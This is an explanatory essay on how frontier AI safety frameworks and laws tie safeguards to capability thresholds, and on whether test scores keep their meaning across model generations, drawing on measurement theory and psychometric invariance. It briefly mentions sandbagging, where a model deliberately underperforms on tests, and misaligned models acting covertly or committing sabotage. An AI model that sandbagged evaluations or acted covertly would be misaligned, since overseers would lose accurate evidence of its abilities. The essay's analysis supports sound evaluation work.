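# Do AI capability thresholds need scales that stay comparable across model generations?

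## What is a capability threshold, and how do test scores bear on it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, commonly called safety frameworks, that tie their safety measures to what those models can do. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Most safety frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, usually described in words, at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. A typical threshold is the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon.

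Twelve developers had published a framework by December 2025, and nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The most common dangers covered are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable tiers of risk.

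Developers use test scores because they cannot tell by inspecting a model whether it could guide a novice through a weapons project, and they cannot run the real experiment either. Instead, they give the model tasks and infer its ability from how many it completes.

### The if-then commitment

Every capability threshold is part of a conditional promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described the promise in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if it needs time to implement them. In Karnofsky's example, X is the ability to walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is whatever it takes to ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from the model.

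Such a promise appeals partly because people can agree to it while disagreeing about the future. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can expect safeguards by then, while someone who thinks they will never arrive has agreed to little more than some testing. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) makes the same argument, with the important condition, given in brackets, that the evaluations are accurate enough.

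METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the scheme with the researcher Paul Christiano, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, on 19 September 2023. Anthropic's first policy (Anthropic, 2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed the company's current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2, described the abilities that would put a later model at ASL-3, and promised to pause training if models became more capable than the company's safeguards could handle. Anthropic conceded that the analogy was weak because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, whereas the upper ASLs were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic therefore had no such systems to measure when it wrote those levels.

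OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Google dates the first version of its framework to May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to write one. By early 2026, every member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's main safety body, had done so, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026).

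### Harm, threshold and trigger score

Anthropic's 2023 policy illustrates three things that people easily confuse. The first is the feared harm, which is thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The second is the capability threshold, which in one case was that a model shows early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously. The third is the trigger score, a result on a named test that the developer treats as evidence that a model may have reached the threshold. In this case, the trigger score was success on at least half of a short list of tasks.

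Whether a model passes half the tasks depends partly on the rules of the test. Anthropic chose tasks that would take a competent human expert roughly two to eight hours each, and allowed about $1,000 of computing per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. It listed only five tasks, so three passes would have been enough. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a model that succeeds one time in ten could easily be improved to succeed much more often. If the tries are independent and the model succeeds on each with probability *p*, it passes the task with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. For *p* = 0.1, that is about 65%, but with five tries it would be about 41%. The same model could therefore score above or below the threshold on the same tasks depending on how many tries it gets, so "50% of tasks" means little without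 that rule.

Linking a harm to a test score takes two inferences. The first runs from the harm to a threshold. Developers work out the routes by which a model could lead to the harm and what it would have to be able to do on each one, which they call threat modelling. The second runs from the threshold to a score, and assumes that the chosen tasks stand in for the ability. Either inference can be wrong while the other is sound. Anthropic set its trigger at passing three of five tasks, but wrote that an ASL-3 model would probably be unable to survive on its own in the outside world. The tasks were simpler precursors to that ability, and Anthropic meant the trigger to go off early.

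Anthropic quantified how early its triggers should come. It undertook to test its models after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power needed to produce a model of that ability without any improvement in training methods), and aimed to set its triggers a factor of six below the level that worried it. Such a buffer is a claim about how far a score is from danger, which is harder to support than a claim that one model is more capable than another. A year later, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic (2026) includes this report in its log of changes to the policy.

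A threshold can also exist without a trigger score. Under the same 2023 policy, a model would also reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberately caused catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. The policy set no number for this criterion because Anthropic was still developing the tests with biosecurity experts. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic wrote that it could not yet specify in much detail which evaluations would decide whether a model had passed a threshold.

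### One assessment from start to finish

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes how Google tested a new model against its framework. The written threshold for cyberattacks is that the model gives attackers enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale. Uplift means how much better people do at a task with a model than without it.

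Google began by studying more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous fifteen years. Its staff went through each attack with one or two specialists, who estimated the cost of every phase. The team then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. These estimates gave Google a way to interpret test scores, because it wanted to learn from the tests roughly how much cheaper the model would make an attack.

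Google used a task suite, which is a fixed collection of tasks for scoring a capability. The suite consisted of hacking challenges at the level of an experienced security professional. Google had dropped its other cyber tests because they added little information beyond these challenges.

Testers next try to draw out the model's best performance, using prompts, tools, extra training and computing budget. This is called elicitation. For example, they might ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, or let it try many times and keep the best attempt. Anthropic's review of its first year found that some of its tests had lacked these basic techniques. Testers may also use a scaffold, which is software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act in many steps. For a hacking challenge, the scaffold might run each command the model writes and return the output so that the model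 can choose its next step. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google aims to test models with the scaffolding and computing power that people are likely to use in the threat scenarios that concern the company. Some developers also keep versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) recommends this practice.

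Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of the suite, but none of the 13 in a newer version from beginning to end. The first result is close to saturation, where models score so near a test's maximum that the test no longer separates them. A later model, however much stronger, could solve only one more challenge. The newer set has the opposite problem, because a considerably weaker model would also have scored zero.

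Google compared the result with its version of a trigger, which it calls an alert threshold. It sets this threshold to give warning that a model may reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment. Gemini 3 Pro met the alert threshold, as two earlier Gemini models had, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold itself. Google released the model and kept its cyber safeguards running as a precaution.

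Crossing the alert threshold on the test therefore triggered an inquiry, and experts in the field settled the question. Under the 2026 version of the framework, Google may change the alert threshold after such an inquiry if it judges that the model is still far from the dangerous level and that the risk is acceptable. If Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it applies safeguards accordingly.

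### Ruling out and ruling in

That last rule depends on the difference between ruling a capability out and ruling it in. Most of the tests that developers run are easier than the dangerous task itself. For example, answering questions about virology is easier than coaching a beginner through the production of a pathogen, so a model that could do the coaching could presumably answer the questions. If it cannot answer them, the developer can rule the dangerous capability out. But a high score leaves the matter open, because Google describes the knowledge in its multiple-choice questions as necessary but not sufficient for helping an attacker. To rule a capability in, a developer needs a high score on a test close to the real task.

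A low score rules out a capability only if the testers tried hard to get a high one. The model may have failed because the prompt was poor or a tool was missing, because its training made it refuse, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. This is still a problem for ruling out capabilities, because tests show only the best performance the testers managed to get, which may fall short of the best the model could do. High scores can also mislead, for instance when a model has memorised the answers from its training data. A false alarm takes up time and leads to further testing, while a missed capability may leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

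The Frontier Model Forum describes human expert performance as a common cut-off for ruling out that a model has reached a capability threshold. If novices working with the model still do much worse than specialists on the key technical steps, the developer infers that a "bottleneck" (a difficulty that has so far kept people from causing the harm) remains. This assumes that risk becomes unacceptable only when novices come near expert level. Test scores can't confirm that assumption, which has to come from the threat model.

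Evidence for ruling in is much harder to get. Karnofsky's ideal experiment would take determined people with no relevant expertise, give some of them the model and the others only ordinary sources, and count how many in each group build and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but developers can set people laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts and use harmless materials. These trials are slow and expensive.

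Anthropic's models came to pass most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a large laboratory trial to resolve the question, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

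It is easiest to rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold while models are weak, and the easy argument stops working as they improve. When the evidence was ambiguous, Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. That deals with the immediate danger, but Anthropic acknowledged that because it was uncertain itself, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

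Even a sound conclusion that a model lacks a capability may not last, because a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with tools that appear after its release. A developer sets a cut-off score once, based on the models, elicitation methods and tasks of the time. As all three change, the same score may represent a different ability.

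## Do safety frameworks actually trigger on fixed scores?

Very few published safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a fixed test score, such as 60%. In most of them, people at the company decide whether a model fits a written description. If a framework did rely on a fixed score, any drift in what that score meant would directly affect decisions about dangerous models.

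### The clearest numerical rules

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leaders, comes closest to the popular picture of a framework that triggers on fixed scores. The developer sets a cut-off score for each of several benchmarks. Some test general knowledge, mathematics and programming, while others test skills more closely related to dangerous uses, such as answering questions about laboratory protocols or finding flaws in software. The developer may treat a model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk only while it scores below every cut-off and has not been given special training on chemical or biological data.

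METR left the cut-offs blank but supplied reference scores. On one set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, a human expert scored 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. The template places the cut-off significantly below the experts and the reference models. A cut-off chosen this way is a comparison with particular 2024 models, expressed as a score. It keeps its meaning only if later developers give the same test in the same way, which for both models meant 32 attempts at each question, with the most common answer counted.

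Crossing a cut-off only moves the developer to a second stage of the policy, in which it runs more intensive tests for specific dangerous abilities. The required safeguards are tied to those abilities, which the developer defines for itself, rather than to the benchmark score. METR concedes that simple benchmarks are an approximate proxy for risky capabilities, and lets the developer change the benchmarks or the cut-offs with a committee's approval.

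METR singles out Magic and xAI for their heavy emphasis on benchmark numbers. Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming, used a score on a coding benchmark and promised to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed coding models at the frontier. It described the capabilities that worried it in words, though some descriptions include numbers. One describes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to discover previously unknown software flaws, which nobody can determine from a coding benchmark score.

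xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has the firmest numerical cut-offs of any of these frameworks. Its criteria for deploying a system are that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and that it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model states under pressure with what it states when asked neutrally. These are not capability thresholds, because they limit how a system behaves rather than what it is able to do. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would pass if it reliably declined to.

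### Scores as indicators

The larger frameworks do have numerical cut-offs for capability, but these sit one level below the threshold itself. For example, reaching Google's alert threshold for hacking challenges starts an inquiry. Anthropic puts its figures in system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models.

Under METR's template, the developer publishes two numbers for each dangerous ability. The first is an early warning threshold, a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the ability. The second is its best estimate of what a model with the ability would score. Suppose the first is 40% and the second 70%. The developer would be confident that a model scoring 30% lacks the ability, but a score of 55% would be inconclusive, and the developer would need other evidence. Because the two numbers are in a separate document, the developer can revise them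 when the test changes without changing the capability threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used an early warning with no numerical cutoff. If a model could not complete a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks on its own, Anthropic would treat that as enough to rule out the model having reached either of Anthropic's two thresholds for automated AI research. The policy did not specify how many tasks make a wide range, so whoever designed the test had to choose a number.

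This sort of indicator is useful as long as models fail it. By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic was already having difficulty ruling out the lower of the two thresholds for automated AI research, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, rather than rely on its own judgement alone. To keep that promise, Anthropic has to know whether a new model is more capable than Opus 4.5, which it can often tell without knowing how close either model is to replacing a researcher.

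### How Anthropic moved from set tests to arguments

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy, which set a threshold of three passes out of five tasks, came close to a fixed-score rule and lasted about a year. Anthropic regarded the five tasks as placeholders and had replaced them in its latest tests by the time it reviewed the policy in 2024. It listed the change as a possible lapse because the policy named the tasks and, on one reading, had to be amended before they were replaced.

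In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance. Instead, it would make an affirmative case that each model was far enough below every threshold. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), predefined tests could miss new risks or be triggered well before a model reached the level of real concern, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

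Anthropic also changed its mind about the level it had originally set for self-replication. It came to think that a model at that level would not need the stronger safeguards, so reaching it would now lead only to further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had picked the level partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. The mistake was about how much harm the ability could do, so a test whose scores meant exactly the same thing for every model would not have prevented it.

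By version 2.2, in May 2025, the affirmative case had four parts. Anthropic had to:

- map the likeliest and most serious routes to harm;
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills;
- show that testers with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw those skills out of it;
- forecast how far further training and elicitation would raise the results before the next full round of tests.

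The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decided whether the case was good enough. If it wasn't, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This default served much of the purpose that people commonly assume a fixed score serves, because it determined what the company would do when the evidence was unclear. Anthropic expected that it might spend a substantial period applying safeguards to models that were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

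Anthropic confirmed this uncertainty when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, reporting that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The default had worked well enough in ambiguous cases while Anthropic could apply the safeguards without being sure they were needed. At the next levels, one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards in place alone, so it would matter more that the default gives others only weak grounds to act.

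Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) defines thresholds in words but has no fixed list of safeguards for future levels. It recommends that any developer whose models pass a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it unilaterally. Its own promises are more modest, such as maintaining its existing protections against the misuse of models for weapons. This version also introduced Anthropic's admission that it could not specify in much detail which evaluations would be decisive, which was still in the policy in July.

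Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, illustrates such an argument. Its case that misaligned models (ones pursuing goals their developers did not intend) are unlikely to cause a catastrophe rests on eight numbered claims. The first, about ability, is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Most of the others are about how likely a model is to have bad goals and whether Anthropic's precautions would limit the damage. A test score can support the first claim without settling the conclusion, which also depends on the other claims.

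Taking the scores out of the policy did not make the thresholds stable. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it excluded the case where AI greatly speeds up research but overall progress still holds steady or slows, and it conceded that the threshold had been hard to put into practice. In May it also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, which had covered damage far beyond that of COVID-19, to include comparable damage.

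So descriptions can drift, as scores can, but Anthropic has to publish any change of wording, and anyone can compare the two versions. If a test gets easier because models have better tools, the figure in the policy stays the same, so comparing versions would not reveal the change.

According to Anthropic, version 3.4 was still current on 2 December 2026. In a securities filing of 10 November, the company had declared that it had met one of its most serious thresholds, the one for a doubled pace of AI progress. It didn't rely on a test score. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), says Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

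### Do vaguer thresholds weaken accountability?

An outsider with access to a model can check whether it passes three tasks out of five, but has no comparable way to check whether a developer's argument about risk is strong. A company that wants to sell a model may also be easily persuaded by its own argument. Anthropic accepts part of this criticism, writing that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment and that the best remedy would probably be for third parties to judge the arguments.

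Williams and Freund analysed the February rewrite in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They were more concerned with who applies the thresholds than with how the thresholds are worded. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact from its reports. The policy makes outside review compulsory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's own interpretation of a loosely worded threshold therefore largely determines whether outside review is compulsory. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to ask for a review.

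Williams and Freund also report an argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because crossing one would have meant very costly safeguards or even a pause. On balance, they prefer a company that is honest about its constraints to one that retains commitments it won't follow.

A fixed score would not have removed that incentive. A company that wants to stay below 50% can put less effort into elicitation, choose harder tasks, or change the policy. An Anthropic employee pointed out in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the rewrite, that the company had always been able to revise its commitments, even though many people considered them binding.

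The complaint is right that a number gives critics something definite to point to. It explains less well what Anthropic gave up in February 2026, because Anthropic had removed its prespecified tests sixteen months earlier. The February changes mostly weakened its commitments about what it would do if a threshold were crossed. Williams and Freund's main concern was that Anthropic no longer implied it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable.

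### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare with

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also describe their thresholds in words. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the versions METR compared in December 2025, differ mainly in what they compare a model with.

OpenAI compares its models with a baseline from a fixed year, which keeps the comparison from moving. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In AI research, the equivalent level is a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Amazon's threshold for weapons is instead based on help beyond what other public research and existing tools provide. If existing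 tools include last year's AI models, each new model may add only a little, and a long series of models could become very dangerous without any one of them crossing the threshold. Anthropic guards against this in its threshold for new weapons by comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

Google's thresholds for misuse depend on harm. A model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives to people with low or medium resources adds to expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This is closer to what people care about than OpenAI's wording, but it requires more evidence. Under OpenAI's wording, a tester could estimate how much better novices do with a model than with the tools of 2021. To apply Google's, a tester would also have to estimate how many people would try, how often they would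 succeed and how much damage they would do.

Google and OpenAI are more alike on automated research. Google has one level for a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost, and another for AI progress that is substantially faster than historical rates. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes improvement at five times the speed of 2024.

None of these definitions contains a test score, and under Google's 2026 revision a score alone still cannot determine whether a model has reached a threshold. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because they are flexible across different models and contexts while the understanding of the risks is still developing. Developers can therefore replace a test without rewriting the threshold. They still have to judge whether the old and new tests are evidence of the same ability, and the threshold's wording provides little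 guidance.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers do use fixed numbers, but they apply them to the computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Developers can estimate the count before training starts, and the unit stays the same across developers and years.

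The ability a developer can get from a given number of training operations changes over time. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic gives an example of ordinary progress in which developers use three times as much compute each year and become three times as efficient with it. At that rate of efficiency improvement, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations two years later by using 10^25 / 3^2, or about 1.1 × 10^24, which is well below the EU's threshold. To keep the threshold at the same level of ability, lawmakers would have to divide it by three every year, and they would need to know that three was the right number. Better prompts and scaffolds add to the problem because they improve what a model can do without adding any training operations.

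Anthropic tried to correct for this by measuring effective compute. In version 2.2, a model's effective compute rises by a factor of *K* if its performance on relevant tasks improves as much as it would have if the original model had been trained with *K* times the compute. Anthropic had to infer this quantity from test performance, so the measure depended on test scores continuing to mean the same thing. It also didn't cover improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation after the main training run. Anthropic had no good measure of those, so it required a new assessment once six months' worth had built up.

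The drift matters less in these laws than it would in a safety framework, because the laws use compute mainly to decide which models and developers to cover. They let developers set the capability thresholds. Senate Bill 53 prescribes no score. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must define at least one risk tier that its model has not yet reached. A developer whose model reaches the top tier must therefore add a higher one, for models that do not exist yet.

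### Five kinds of rule

The rules in these frameworks and laws fall into five kinds, based on what triggers them. Many policies combine several kinds. For example, METR's template uses fixed scores to determine when to begin testing for described capabilities. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic decided when to test again by comparing a model with the last one it had fully tested.

| Kind of rule | Example | What it sets off | What can drift |
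|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed score | METR's template: a model reaches any one of the listed benchmark cut-offs | Fuller testing for dangerous abilities | The tasks, the elicitation, and so the ability that a given score represents |
| Described capability | Anthropic, version 2.2: a model can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | Stronger security and a written case about misalignment risks | How assessors read the words, and which tests they accept as evidence |
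| Input quantity | EU AI Act: training takes more than 10^25 operations | Legal duties for the developer | How much ability the same amount of compute buys |
| Rate of progress | Anthropic, version 3.4: AI capabilities improve at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI | Ambitious security projects and closer monitoring of AI development | The measure of progress, and the estimate of the earlier pace |
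| Comparison with another model | Anthropic: a new model clearly exceeds Claude Opus 4.5 | A report on the risk of sabotage | How large a lead counts as clear, and whether both models had equally good elicitation |

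## What must hold of a scale for a fixed cut-off to keep its meaning?

A fixed cut-off keeps its meaning if all models that score exactly at the cut-off have the same ability, whether they are old or new. This is a weaker requirement than people often have in mind when they ask for comparable scores. The scale does not need equal units, so a rise from 40% to 50% need not be as large an improvement as a rise from 80% to 90%. Whether a model at the cut-off is dangerous is a separate question, which depends on how scores relate to harm.

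### Types of scale

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to work out whether anyone could measure human sensation, such as how loud a sound seems. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report in 1940. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale had been the committee's test case, thought the dispute was really about what counts as measurement. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), he defined measurement broadly, as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and classified scales by which changes to the numerals preserve what they represent.

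On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. Geologists could renumber three minerals 1, 10 and 500 instead of 1, 2 and 3, and nothing would be lost as long as the harder mineral kept the higher number. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, so the permitted changes have the form *x′* = *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive, as when someone converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so only the unit can change. (Stevens had a fourth type, the nominal scale, for numbers that are only labels, like those on football shirts.)

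The type of scale a test score belongs to depends on what the score is supposed to measure. A score of 60% is twice 30% as a count of completed tasks, but as a measure of ability the score is only ordinal until someone shows otherwise. The tasks that take a model from 30% to 60% may be much closer together in difficulty than those that take it from 60% to 90%. Stevens thought most of the scales psychologists used were ordinal too, and described intelligence tests as ordinal scales that try to approximate interval ones.

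This classification leads to a test for numerical claims. In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) call a numerical statement meaningful if and only if every permitted rescaling leaves its truth or falsity unchanged. A meaningful statement in this sense can still be false. Suppose the temperature was 100 degrees Fahrenheit yesterday and is 110 today. The ratio is 1.10, but in Celsius the same two temperatures are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15. The claim that today is "ten per cent hotter" is therefore not meaningful, because its truth depends on the scale. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If the temperature goes from 60 to 79 to 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

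### A cut-off needs order, not equal units

The statement "Model X is above the cut-off" passes this test even on an ordinal scale, as long as the tester rescales the cut-off along with the score. If *s* is the model's score, *c* the cut-off and *f* any function that preserves order, then *s* > *c* exactly when *f*(*s*) > *f*(*c*). For example, a score of 60% is above a cut-off of 50%, and if the tester squares both numbers, 0.36 is still above 0.25.

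Claims about the size of a gap fail the test. Suppose one model scores 70% where its predecessor scored 50%, and another scores 95% where its predecessor scored 80%. The first gain is larger in percentage points, 20 against 15. But statisticians often convert percentages to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and on that scale the second gain is larger, 1.56 against 0.85. Both scales put the four scores in the same order. Without a reason to prefer one scale, we can't say which model improved more.

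Conclusions about the gaps between models can depend on the choice of units with real benchmarks too. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six models' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. A gap of one percentage point between models on the old exam corresponded to about 1.3 points on the new one, so the new exam seemed to spread the models out. In log-odds, a gap of one unit corresponded to 0.98 units, so the spread hardly changed. Six models are too few to settle the exact figures.

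A fixed cut-off therefore doesn't need a benchmark with equal units, but a safety buffer or a rate of progress expressed in benchmark points does.

Rescaling changes only the numbers used to report test results. A fixed cut-off can come to represent a different ability without any rescaling. If a tester replaces a hard task with an easy one, or if newer models have practised that kind of task, scores rise while the cut-off stays the same.

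### Measurement invariance

Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental abilities and traits, call the missing condition measurement invariance. Formally,

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability).

Measurement invariance means that once the tester knows a model's ability, knowing its group gives no further information about its likely score. For a capability threshold, the groups might be the models of 2024 and those of 2026. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025), which argues against using human tests on AI models, takes its definition from the psychometrician William Meredith and treats invariance as necessary for any valid comparison between populations. In the general definition quoted in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, "group" can be any variable other than the ability itself, which would include the date, the scaffold or the company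 running the test.

The condition covers the whole spread of possible scores as well as the expected score. If two models both have an expected score of 45%, the one whose scores vary more will cross a 50% cut-off more often. For a single pass-or-fail task, the expected score determines the spread, because it is the probability of passing.

Under "metric" invariance, one of the weaker forms of invariance, a scale can have equal units even though a fixed cut-off represents different abilities in different groups. Sühr and colleagues use a linear model in which a score equals a starting level, plus a slope times the ability, plus noise. Metric invariance requires the slope to be the same for both groups, but the starting level may differ. Suppose each unit of ability adds 10 points for every model, but old models start from 30 and new ones from 40. The units are equal within and across the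 groups, so gains are comparable, but a cut-off of 50 represents ability 2 in an old model and ability 1 in a new one.

Psychometricians call a failure of invariance on a particular task differential item functioning. The task is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* uses the example of a reading test, where answers should depend only on how well a pupil reads. If one cohort does better on a question than equally good readers from another cohort, that question shows differential item functioning. An AI equivalent would be a hacking challenge whose solution appeared online after the old models' training ended and before the new models' training began.

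A difference in average scores doesn't show that invariance has failed, because new models should score higher than old ones if they are more able. To check invariance, testers have to compare models of equal ability. They can't observe ability directly, so they have to estimate it from other tasks.

### A worked example

A common model of test results makes the chance of success depend on the difference between ability and difficulty:

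expected score = σ(ability − difficulty), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a suite has many tasks, all of difficulty 2. A model of ability 2 has an expected score of σ(2 − 2), or 50%. The developer sets its cut-off at 50% because it believes stronger safeguards become necessary at ability 2.

Suppose the tasks now become easier without the models becoming more able in the sense the developer cares about, perhaps because discussions of similar tasks have entered the training data. If the effective difficulty falls by 0.85, to 1.15, a model of ability 2 scores σ(0.85), or 70%. A model of ability 1.15 now reaches the cut-off, though it would have scored only 30% under the old conditions.

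If the developer knew the size of the shift, it could move the cut-off to 70%. Otherwise, it will apply safeguards to models that don't need them. The opposite error is more dangerous. If the tasks had become harder by 0.85, for example because a tool in the test environment had stopped working, models would not reach the cut-off until their ability was 2.85, and the developer would treat models between 2 and 2.85 as safe.

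The effect is smaller if only some of the tasks shift. If half of them become easier by 0.85, a model of ability 2 scores about 60%, and models reach the cut-off at an ability of about 1.58. Tasks that become easier may also offset others that become harder, so the total score can stay the same even when individual tasks change considerably.

The shift can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a developer tested an old model of ability 2 before the change, and it scored 50%. A new model of ability 1.5, tested afterwards, scores 59%, so it looks stronger although it is weaker. If the developer tests both models under the new conditions, and the change helps both equally, the old model scores 70% and correctly ranks above the new one.

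Some failures of invariance leave the cut-off unchanged. Suppose a change leaves the difficulty at 2 but makes the tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, so that the formula becomes σ(2 × (ability − 2)). A model of ability 3 goes from 73% to 88%, and a model of ability 1 from 27% to 12%, but a model of ability 2 still scores 50%. Invariance has to hold only at the cut-off for the cut-off to keep its meaning, so a developer can concentrate its checks there. Measuring how far a model is below the cut-off requires invariance over the whole range between them.

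### How large are the shifts in practice?

A shift of 0.85 is smaller than the average shifts found in one comparison across languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) measures how the difficulty of the same questions changes for language models when the questions are not in English. On a set of school mathematics problems in ten other languages, 48% of the questions tested functioned differently, and the average shift in difficulty was 1.14 on the scale used in the worked example. On MMLU, 32% functioned differently, and the average shift was 1.50. Across both tests, the chance of a correct answer changed by about 22 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the question's difficulty. These averages ignore direction, so some of the shifts may cancel out in a total score. A new language is also probably a bigger change than a new generation of models.

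Memorised test questions can shift scores by close to the 20 points in the worked example. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared models' answers to published questions with their answers to paraphrases that test the same skill. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording. Models that researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions scored an average of 18.7 percentage points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after a correction for paraphrases that were harder for all models.

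Among 47 publicly released models, though, ranking by paraphrases gave almost the same order as ranking by originals, with a correlation of 0.997 and no model moving more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that memorisation raises scores without much changing the order, and add that people use leaderboards almost entirely for comparison. A fixed cut-off, however, depends on the scores themselves. If every model gains ten points from memorised questions, the ranking stays the same but every model reaches the cut-off too early. Xiao and Cheng's method is also better at detecting differences between models than a gain common to all of them, because it measures each model against a Llama 2 model from 2023 that they assume to be clean.

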